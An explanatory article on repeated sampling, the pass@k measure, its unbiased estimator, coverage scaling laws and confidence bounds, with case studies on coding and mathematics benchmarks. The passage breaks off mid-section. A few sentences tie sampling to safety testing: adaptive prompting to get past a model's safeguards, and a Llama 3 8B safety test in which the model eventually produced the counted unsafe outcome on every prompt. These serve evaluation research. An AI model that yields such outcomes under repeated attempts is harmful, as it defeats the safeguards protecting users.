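# Repeated Sampling, pass@k and Majority Voting as Evidence of Latent Capability in Language Models

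## One attempt as one draw, and how pass@k is measured

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same problem many times and collecting the separate answers. Language models produce text partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Researchers use repeated sampling to measure how often a model succeeds, to get better answers, and to look for abilities that a single try would miss. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. Majority voting uses the same tries to choose a single answer, the most frequent one. Researchers disagree about whether an occasional success shows that a model "can" do something, and the answer affects how companies and governments judge a model's usefulness and dangers.

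### Answers as random draws

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the answer or reaches a length limit. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states formally that each token comes from a distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so a complete answer is one draw from a distribution over possible answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance the less probable tokens get. At temperature zero the software should always take the most probable token, but *How Reproducible Are Evaluation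 Conclusions?* (2026) warns that two runs may still differ. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how much results vary between runs, reports that most of the providers it covered, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, do not let users set the seed, the number that fixes the random choices.

An attempt, which many papers call a sample, is one complete, independent output for a fixed prompt and fixed settings. For an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, an attempt is one whole run. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model fix bugs in real software and counted its entire exchange with its editing tools as a single attempt.

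A model's success probability p on a problem is the chance that a single attempt is correct, which is the total probability of all the correct answers it could give. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat p as a fixed but generally unknown number. Repeated attempts can have different outcomes, but p stays the same. They also stress that p measures a problem's difficulty for a particular model under a particular way of grading. The same problem may be much easier for another model.

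A checker, called a "verifier" in many papers, decides whether an attempt is correct. For a program, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. For a formal proof, it is a proof checker such as Lean, and for a mathematical word problem, it is an answer key. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a checker. The simplest score on a benchmark is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the problems.

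Such an average can hide large differences between problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on public code, on HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex had a success probability of 0.9 on a problem that asks for a function adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 on one about summing certain odd numbers in a list, and 0.005 on one about undoing a simple scrambling of letters. Anyone who saw only a single attempt at the scrambling problem would probably have concluded that Codex could not write the function, although one attempt in 200 succeeds on average.

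Cases like this motivate the term latent capability, meaning an ability that a model's usual single attempts do not show but that more attempts, better prompting or light training bring out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models which fail a plain test without tools often succeed once the testers prompt and equip them better. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) complained that many leaderboards report only the pass rate of a single attempt. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the best pass@1 they found was 41.4%, while plain repeated sampling reached 60.6% within 200 attempts.

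### The definition of pass@k

An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 0.02 for a problem, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, with 50 attempts and about 98% with 200. Fifty attempts produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one is below 100% because some runs of fifty contain two or three successes and others contain none.

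For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the expected fraction of problems solved within k attempts. The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. If a benchmark contained only the three Codex problems above, their pass@10 values would be roughly 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05, which average to 63%. Averaging the success probabilities first gives 0.36, and putting 0.36 into the formula gives about 99%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this shortcut overstates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems raise the average success probability, but solving them doesn't make the hard problems more likely to be solved.

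The formula also requires attempts to be independent. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that use the results of earlier attempts to shape later ones, such as repairing code after reading its error messages or adapting a prompt to get past a model's safeguards. A cruder mistake is to count one program's test cases as separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls this a category error, since a program that passes nine out of ten tests is still one failed attempt.

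Milletarì and Kundu compare pass@k with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. At p = 0.9, pass@8 is practically 1, while pass^8 is about 0.43. A user who wants a dependable assistant cares about pass^k.

### From SPoC to Codex

The measure comes from research on turning descriptions into programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated pseudocode, a line-by-line account of a program in ordinary English, into C++. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search procedure combined them into whole programs and tried these one after another. The score, called the "success rate at B", was the share of test examples for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. Using the top translation of every line gave a working program in 25.6% of cases, and allowing 100 trials raised this to 44.7%.

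The search tried combinations in order of probability, starting with the most probable, and the better versions used compiler errors to decide what to try next. The trials were therefore not random draws, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not describe them. The system could try its candidates on public tests, but it had to submit one final program, which counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests. The following year, *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same data and again scored search methods by the fraction of problems they solved within B attempts.

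In the 2021 Codex paper, Chen and colleagues credited pass@k to Kulal's group and gave it its present form. They replaced the guided search with independent random attempts at the same prompt, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the unit tests. They ran the code instead of comparing its text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues later applied the measure, which they called coverage, to formal proofs and to math problems with known answers, using up to 10,000 attempts per problem.

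### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Since p can't be observed directly, pass@k has to be estimated. The most literal way is to make exactly k attempts at each problem and record whether any succeeded. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem, for values of k up to 100, and reused them to estimate pass@k.

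Suppose that an evaluator has made n attempts at a problem and the checker has accepted c of them. What would have happened if the evaluator had made only k of these attempts? There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of different subsets of that size. A subset contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such subsets. The share of subsets with at least one success is therefore

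1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 subsets of five attempts. Of these, 56 contain only failures, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.778.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment the estimates would average out to the true pass@k. Any particular five of the ten attempts are independent draws, so all five fail with probability (1 − p)^5. This holds for each of the 252 subsets, so the expected share of all-failure subsets is also (1 − p)^5. The overlap between subsets affects how much the estimate varies, but not its average.

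A tempting shortcut takes c/n as the value of p and puts it into the formula. In the example this gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, or 0.672. The difference lies in how the two methods work out the chance of five failures:

- choosing five different attempts: 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 0.222
- putting each attempt back before choosing the next: 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 = 0.328

The shortcut can count the same failure several times, whereas a real new attempt would have been a new chance to succeed. The shortcut gives a lower result than the other method when one to nine of the ten attempts are correct, and the same result when none or all are.

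| Correct attempts out of 10 | pass@5 by counting subsets | pass@5 from c/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.969 |

Counting subsets is right on average, and the shortcut never gives a higher result and usually gives a lower one, so the shortcut is too low on average. If p is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672, which is also what the shortcut gives for two successes in ten attempts. But an evaluator will not always see two successes. Compared with two, one success lowers the shortcut's result by 0.26, while three raise it by only 0.16. Averaged over all possible counts, weighted by their probability, the shortcut gives about 0.594.

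Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k, and that the shortcut's results can look better just because the evaluator made more attempts. Two laboratories could therefore publish different scores for the same model only because they sampled it a different number of times.

The unbiased estimator needs at least k attempts per problem, as Kazdan and colleagues point out, so it cannot estimate pass@k when k is larger than the number of attempts made, n. When n equals k, the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, which is noisy. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making two to four times as many attempts as the largest k of interest. If no attempt succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, though the true success probability p may well be above zero.

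### What the number depends on besides the model

Changing the test set-up can change p even when the model stays the same. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined this in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, using nine small reasoning models on mathematics problems. They also collected the settings used for published scores on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. The token limit for each attempt ranged from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of attempts used to calculate pass@1 ranged from 1 to 64, which makes the scores hard to compare.

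In these tests, models trained to follow instructions scored lower when the prompt left out the chat template, the standard wrapping that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Shorter token limits also lowered scores, because an answer cut off before its conclusion usually counts as wrong, even if the model could have finished the problem.

Answer extraction is easier to overlook. A mathematics attempt may run to thousands of words, and software has to find the final answer and decide whether forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 are the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise testing for mathematical equivalence instead of matching characters. They ran one model through two evaluation packages that differ in both answer extraction and prompt templates, and it scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one and 17.7% with the other. Another model scored 26.6% with both. Each figure averages three runs of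 30 problems, so the first model's gap was about four answers in 90 and may be partly luck. Hardware also affected scores, which differed by up to eight percentage points between computing clusters for one model.

The checker determines what counts as success. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and p there is the chance of passing those tests, which is not quite the chance of writing a correct program. A checker that accepts wrong answers raises p, and one that rejects right answers lowers it.

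### Coverage and selection

Pass@k credits a model if at least one of its k attempts is correct, even if no one could tell which one. The existence of a correct answer among the attempts is usually called coverage, and picking it out is called selection. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that already knows the unit tests and chooses the best of k attempts. A programmer who wants one suggestion from a coding assistant typically has no tests for code that hasn't been written yet, and so can't select an answer this way.

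Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct stand-alone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they picked one of the 100 without using the tests, choosing the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, they solved 44.5%. That is about a sixth of the gain possible with the oracle.

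Better selectors can recover much more. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. One attempt repaired 67.0% of the faults, and eight attempts included a correct repair for 79.0%. A selection procedure without access to the hidden tests reached 76.4%, using model-based critics to throw out bad candidates and then a comparator to judge the rest in pairs. In another experiment, they kept a fixed pool of attempts from a different model, so coverage could not change, and gave the comparator more information about the software. It then recovered 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%.

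The distinction hardly matters when a sound checker is available while the model is in use. A mathematician who needs a formal proof can run every attempt through Lean and keep one that passes, and Brown and colleagues observe that in such settings better coverage directly improves performance. Most other work has no such checker, so users must choose an answer by a vote among the attempts, a learned judge or their own reading. Bay and Yearick therefore hold that coverage shows what a model could achieve with a checker it usually won't have, and that the selection method determines the accuracy users get.

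## How coverage grows with the number of attempts

Extra attempts cannot lower coverage, but how fast they raise it depends on how the success probability p varies across problems. The best-known measurements are from Brown and colleagues (2024).

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues used five benchmarks. They took 128 random problems each from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder math problems. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 problems that a model must prove in Lean. CodeContests contains programming competition problems and checks each program on test cases that the model cannot see. SWE-bench Lite, like SWE-bench Verified, consists of software bugs to fix, and the project's own tests check each fix.

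On the mathematics and competition problems, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, each made 10,000 independent attempts at every problem. SWE-bench Lite needs longer inputs than these models accept, so the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a programming model, and stopped at 250 attempts per fault to save money.

Coverage rose smoothly on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time, a combination of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% of the issues with one attempt. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, though majority voting improved very little over the same range. GPT-4o beat all three models when each had one attempt, but all three exceeded its single-attempt score with enough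 attempts.

The scores are now dated, since GPT-5.4 nano solves 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. The growth in coverage is still interesting, especially for the weakest models in the study. Coverage for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a more than 300-fold increase. On MATH, the 160-million-parameter Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% to 57%, though only the final answer counted, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

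On CodeContests, however, all eight Pythia models scored zero, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Their paper's title alludes to the infinite monkey theorem, which holds that a monkey hitting keys at random forever will eventually type any given text. A model that gives every possible text some probability would likewise solve every problem with unlimited attempts, but Pythia's results show that 10,000 can be far too few.

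Brown and colleagues point to AlphaCode, an earlier competitive programming system that sampled on a larger scale and whose performance was still improving at a million samples per problem. AlphaCode also attached different descriptive tags to its prompts to make the attempts more varied, while the 2024 study relied on temperature alone.

### Five cheap attempts against one expensive attempt

Repeated sampling costs money, so a fair comparison requires fixing the budget or at least reporting it. Brown and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Lite, giving every model the same tools and calculating costs from the prices at the time.

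| Model | Attempts per fault | Cost per attempt | Faults repaired | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five attempts by the cheap model repaired more faults than one attempt by either expensive model, at less than a third of the cost. The saving depends on having tests that identify the successful attempt.

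At equal amounts of computation, the 8B Llama model had higher coverage than the 70B model on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the 70B model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests. When p is small, k attempts produce about k × p successes on average, so a model that uses a tenth as much computation per attempt has higher coverage on a hard problem only if its p is more than a tenth of the larger model's. A small model that almost never writes a working competition program does not meet this condition, however little computation it uses.

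### A formula for the curve

For several of the models, coverage rose almost in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, so that each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. Such a line can't continue forever, since coverage stops at 100%. Brown and colleagues therefore fitted a different curve. They borrowed its form from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which had related the average logarithm of the pass rate on coding problems to training compute through a power law. In a power law, doubling one quantity always multiplies the other by the same factor. With c for coverage and k for the number of attempts, the fitted law is

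log(c) ≈ a k^b, or equivalently c ≈ exp(a k^b).

Coverage c is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and a is negative too. The exponent b is also negative, so a k^b approaches zero and c rises towards 1 as the number of attempts k grows. Brown and colleagues call this relationship an exponentiated power law.

On SWE-bench Lite, coverage of 15.9% at k = 1 gives a = log(0.159), or about −1.84, and coverage of 56% at k = 250 gives b of about −0.21. With these values, the formula predicts 27% coverage at k = 5, compared with a measured 29.6%. In the fitted formula, each doubling of k multiplies log(c) by 2^−0.21, or about 0.86.

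Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the law is less exact than those relating a model's training compute to its prediction error. It fits worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct visibly departs from it.

They also noticed that models of the same family have similar coverage curves. When the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis, coverage follows an S-shaped curve. The curves of the different Pythia models on MATH, for example, have nearly the same shape but start climbing at different points, so shifting them horizontally makes them almost coincide. Raising coverage from one given level to another therefore takes about the same multiple of attempts for every model in the family.

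A constant ratio between the models' success probabilities would produce this pattern. When the probability p of success on each attempt is small, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to 1 − e^(−kp), which depends only on the product kp. If a small model's p were a tenth of a large model's on every problem, the small model would need ten times as many attempts to reach any level of coverage, and its curve would match the large model's but be shifted to the right. The matching curves are consistent with this but do not prove it, since different sets of probabilities can have similar averages.

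### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the average over a benchmark's problems follows the fitted power law even though the individual problems do not. On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This decays exponentially, since each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, and exponential decay soon becomes much faster than any power law.

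Schaeffer and colleagues first confirmed the discrepancy in the 2024 data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Each problem plotted separately showed the expected exponential decay, while the average over the same problems followed a power law. The difference must come from how p varies across the benchmark.

Gemma-2B's results on CodeContests suggest that the probability of success varies widely between problems. If every problem had shared the model's average success probability of 0.02%, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86% of them, but they solved 7.1%. Most of the model's successes must therefore have come from a few problems, and its success probability on the rest must have been far below the average.

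Two imaginary benchmarks make the effect easy to calculate. In one, every problem has p = 0.5, so one attempt solves half the problems. The share still unsolved after k attempts is 0.5^k, or about 0.1% at k = 10.

The other benchmark has success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One attempt again solves half the problems on average. To find the unsolved share after k attempts, suppose that a computer decides each attempt by picking a random number between 0 and 1, and that the attempt succeeds if this number is below p. All k attempts fail only if p is the smallest of the k + 1 numbers involved. Since p for a randomly chosen problem is itself spread evenly over the same range, each of the k + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest. The average failure rate is therefore

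∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

At k = 10, the failure rate is 9.1%, about ninety times the rate on the benchmark of identical problems. For large k, this failure rate is approximately 1/k, a power law with exponent −1.

The hardest problems account for the difference. After 100 attempts, a model has almost certainly solved any problem with p = 0.5, but a problem with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved, and one with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance. The problems left after k attempts are therefore mostly those with p around 1/k or less. In the evenly spread benchmark, about one problem in k has a p that low, so the unsolved share falls roughly as 1/k, even though each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially.

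### The lower tail sets the exponent

Real benchmarks rarely have evenly spread probabilities. The Beta distribution covers many other cases with two positive numbers, α and β. Its density, the relative frequency of each value of p, is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1).

The number α controls the density near p = 0, and β controls it near p = 1. Setting both to 1 gives the even spread. If α is below 1, near-impossible problems pile up close to zero, and if it is above 1, they become scarce. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives

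average failure = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large k the expression approaches a constant times k^(−α). The value of β affects the constant, while the exponent depends on α alone.

The share of problems whose per-attempt success probability p is below a small threshold t is roughly proportional to t^α. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so their share is proportional to (1/k)^α, or k^(−α). Problems with moderate or high p affect only the early part of the curve.

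The following table compares three benchmarks on which one attempt solves 50% of the problems. In the last column, α and β are both 0.5, so many problems have a success probability per attempt near 0 and many have one near 1.

| Attempts | Unsolved, all p = 0.5 | Unsolved, p spread evenly | Unsolved, Beta with α = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 5.6% |
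| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

These benchmarks respond very differently to extra sampling, but their single-attempt scores don't show the difference. Halving the unsolved share takes about twice as many attempts when α = 1, four times as many when α = 0.5, and 32 times as many when α = 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a version that does not assume a Beta distribution. If the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), with b now a positive number, then −log(coverage) falls like k^(−b) for large k. The converse holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the average requires a power-law tail of hard problems. Their fits to the measured success rates of the Pythia models show such a tail. The fits needed an upper limit on p, often as low as 0.01 or 0.1, because no problem was easy for these small models.

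The theorems concern −log(coverage), which nearly equals the unsolved share when coverage is high. At 95% coverage, −log(coverage) is 0.051 and the unsolved share is 0.05, but at 10% coverage they are 2.3 and 0.9. The theorems, which are about large k, therefore explain the upper end of a coverage curve better than the beginning, and they do not guarantee any good fit observed on a curve that stops at 7%.

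One plausible reason that so many problems have a very small p is that hard problems need many steps to go right. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, p is 1/1,024, and the model needs about 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this example in an article on mathematics tests. Naskręcki's report *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes a real case with seven conceptual steps, in which one of eleven independent attempts gave the right answer. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a success rate of 1 in 11 would mean that the model got each step right about 71% of the time. Modest differences in reliability per step can therefore make p vary by several orders of magnitude.

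### Curves that do not follow the law

If a benchmark has no near-impossible problems, the share left unsolved falls faster than any power law. For example, if each attempt has at least a 10% chance of success on every problem, the unsolved share after k attempts is at most 0.9^k, which is below 0.003% for k = 100. Schaeffer and colleagues give this explanation for the curve from a safety test of Llama 3 8B, in which the model eventually produced the outcome counted as a success on every prompt.

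On any fixed benchmark that a model can solve completely, the average failure rate must eventually fall exponentially as the number of attempts k grows. A set of 128 problems, for example, has a hardest one, which the model solves with some probability p above zero on each attempt. Once the model has almost certainly solved all the others, the average failure rate depends almost entirely on that problem and shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)^k. A power law can therefore fit the average failure rate over a wide range of k, but not for all k.

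Coverage curves flatten early when some problems have p = 0, or a p too small to matter. If the model can't solve a fifth of the problems, coverage levels off at 80%. Faulty answer keys have the same effect, because the model can get credit for those problems only by giving the same wrong answer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct missed only one of the 128 GSM8K problems in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the benchmark's answer to that problem was wrong.

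### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

Faulty answer keys matter for the most detailed figures on a more recent model. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI, each with a definite answer that a program can check. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the benchmark's three lower tiers, as well as 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web.

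| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

Both curves flatten even on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5, the first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added only 1.5. The exponentiated power law doesn't fit this pattern well, because it requires every doubling to multiply log(c) by the same factor. For GPT-5, that factor rises from 0.86 at the first doubling to 0.96 at the last, where 1 would mean no progress. If the factor had stayed at 0.86, coverage would have reached about 56% at 32 runs.

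Epoch AI also picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. None succeeded. Epoch AI estimated from the shrinking gains that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%, but acknowledged that it might keep rising slowly.

Other models added little. Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, models from several developers solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. In its 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could look up obscure results. The article's guess was that even endless runs of all these models would solve less than 70% of the problems.

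Errors in the test caused part of this flattening. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, far more than the 10% that the 2025 article had allowed for. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version corrected 123 problems in the lower tiers and removed five. Where the old answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly got no credit, however many runs it had. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores rose on the corrected version. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the lower tiers with the new answers. The 70% estimate concerned the models of 2025, so this result doesn't refute it, but it shows that a model available eight months later could solve most of the problems.

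The old figures can't show how much of GPT-5's flattening would remain if the problems were graded against correct answers. The gains from further attempts did fall on the problems as graded, but the level at which the curve seemed to settle is unreliable.

Even a few runs can increase coverage near the edge of a model's ability. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the original benchmark, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a combined total of eight, so each run missed a quarter of the problems the model solved across both.

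### Open problems in mathematics

By 2026 AI models were solving problems that no mathematician had solved, but success rates for these problems are harder to find. The most informative rates come from a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. A model has to write a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, with a budget of $300 per attempt.

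Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts brought Astra's total to five. Across all attempts, it solved one of the five in six of six tries, another in four of four, a third in two of four, and the remaining two in one of three each. All 172 attempts at the other 63 problems failed.

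Coverage therefore rose from 3% to 7%, while the total cost rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000. The extra attempts had larger budgets and varying set-ups, so repetition alone does not explain the increase. Epoch AI does not count the result as a benchmark score. Most problems had no more than five attempts, too few to reveal a per-attempt success rate (p) of 1% or 2%.

These counts bear on a question that the mathematician Dmitry Rybin had raised in May in *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026). He estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro solved minor open problems in 0.4% of single attempts, and asked whether such a model solves 0.4% of problems reliably or has a 0.4% chance on every problem. With 250 attempts per problem, it would solve about 63% of them if the chance were the same for every problem, but still only 0.4% if it always solved the same few and never the others. Rybin thought the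 truth was closer to the second case, but wanted more experiments.

Astra's successes on the Erdős problems also seem to be concentrated on a few problems. It succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. But it solved one problem in all six attempts, which would have been practically impossible if its chance had been 7% on every problem. Its chance of success seems to range from near 1 on a couple of problems to small or zero on most. Astra is a different model and the problems were harder, so these results do not settle Rybin's case, but they are a reason not to expect coverage to grow quickly from a low average score.

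Announcements from AI companies often report successes without the failures needed to estimate p. When OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and computer science in the summer of 2026, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving. OpenAI (2026) did later measure how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computation for one result, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A blog post from the software vendor MindStudio, *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?*, repeats a claim that the success rate was about 48%. If that second-hand figure is right, four attempts would have produced the disproof about 93% of the time.

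In OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026, the model got results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it tried, or 9%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Of the 372, 63% have full solutions and another 27% have solutions to special cases. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computation was roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. We can infer little from this 9% about how often the model would solve any one of the 372 again, or how many of the other 3,600 it would get results on with a tenth or hundredth attempt.

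Using more computation on each attempt may work better than making more attempts. Rybin compared a curve that OpenAI had published for longer reasoning with the results expected from independent attempts, and found that success grew faster with longer reasoning. Combining several methods can cost much more than a single query. In a test by the First Proof project (2026) on ten research problems with known but unpublished solutions, one query per problem to GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a program that combines several methods using the same base model and much more computation, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much.

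## What a limited number of attempts can establish

An evaluator who samples n attempts at each problem can estimate pass@k directly for k up to n. Claims about larger k, including the claim that a model cannot solve a problem, depend on statistical inference.

### Failures on a single problem

Suppose that a model has attempted a problem n times and failed every time. If its success probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject, U, satisfies

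(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a problem, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its success probability p is U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After one failure, U is 0.95, because a model that solves the problem 19 times out of 20 still fails one attempt in 20. After 100 failures, U is about 0.03. If p were equal to that limit, 1,000 attempts would almost surely include a success, since the chance that all of them fail is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

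| Failures without a success | Highest p still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 1,000 new attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | practically 100% |
| 5 | 45% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

For more than about 30 attempts, U is close to 3/n. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text and calculates that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without a false alarm.

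In Epoch AI's Erdős test, a model that failed all five attempts at a problem could still have had a 45% chance of success on each attempt. GPT-5 failed another 100 attempts at each of ten FrontierMath problems, which is stronger evidence that its chance of success was low. It could still have had a 3% chance per attempt on any one of those problems, but almost certainly not on all ten, because the chance of 1,000 failures would then have been less than one in ten trillion. Its average chance of success per attempt across the ten problems was probably below 0.3%.

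Medical researchers face the same difficulty when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same formula and warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

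The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests. The probability that p is below U in a particular test also depends on how common near-impossible problems are, so it may not be 95%. The formula also assumes that the evaluator chose the number of attempts in advance. An evaluator who decides when to stop by watching the results needs a different formula.

Failures alone can't distinguish a rare success from an impossible one, because the lower limit on the success probability p stays at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this outcome in a test that produced no harmful answers. One success in 100 attempts rules out p = 0 if the checker is sound, but it leaves a wide range, with a lower limit of about 0.05% and an upper limit of about 4.7%, each at 95% confidence.

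### Forecasting with a straight line

Many evaluators want to know pass@1,000 but can run only tens of attempts per problem. According to Kazdan and colleagues, the most common way to forecast it is to plot the estimates of pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, for k up to n, the number of attempts per problem, and extend the best-fitting straight line.

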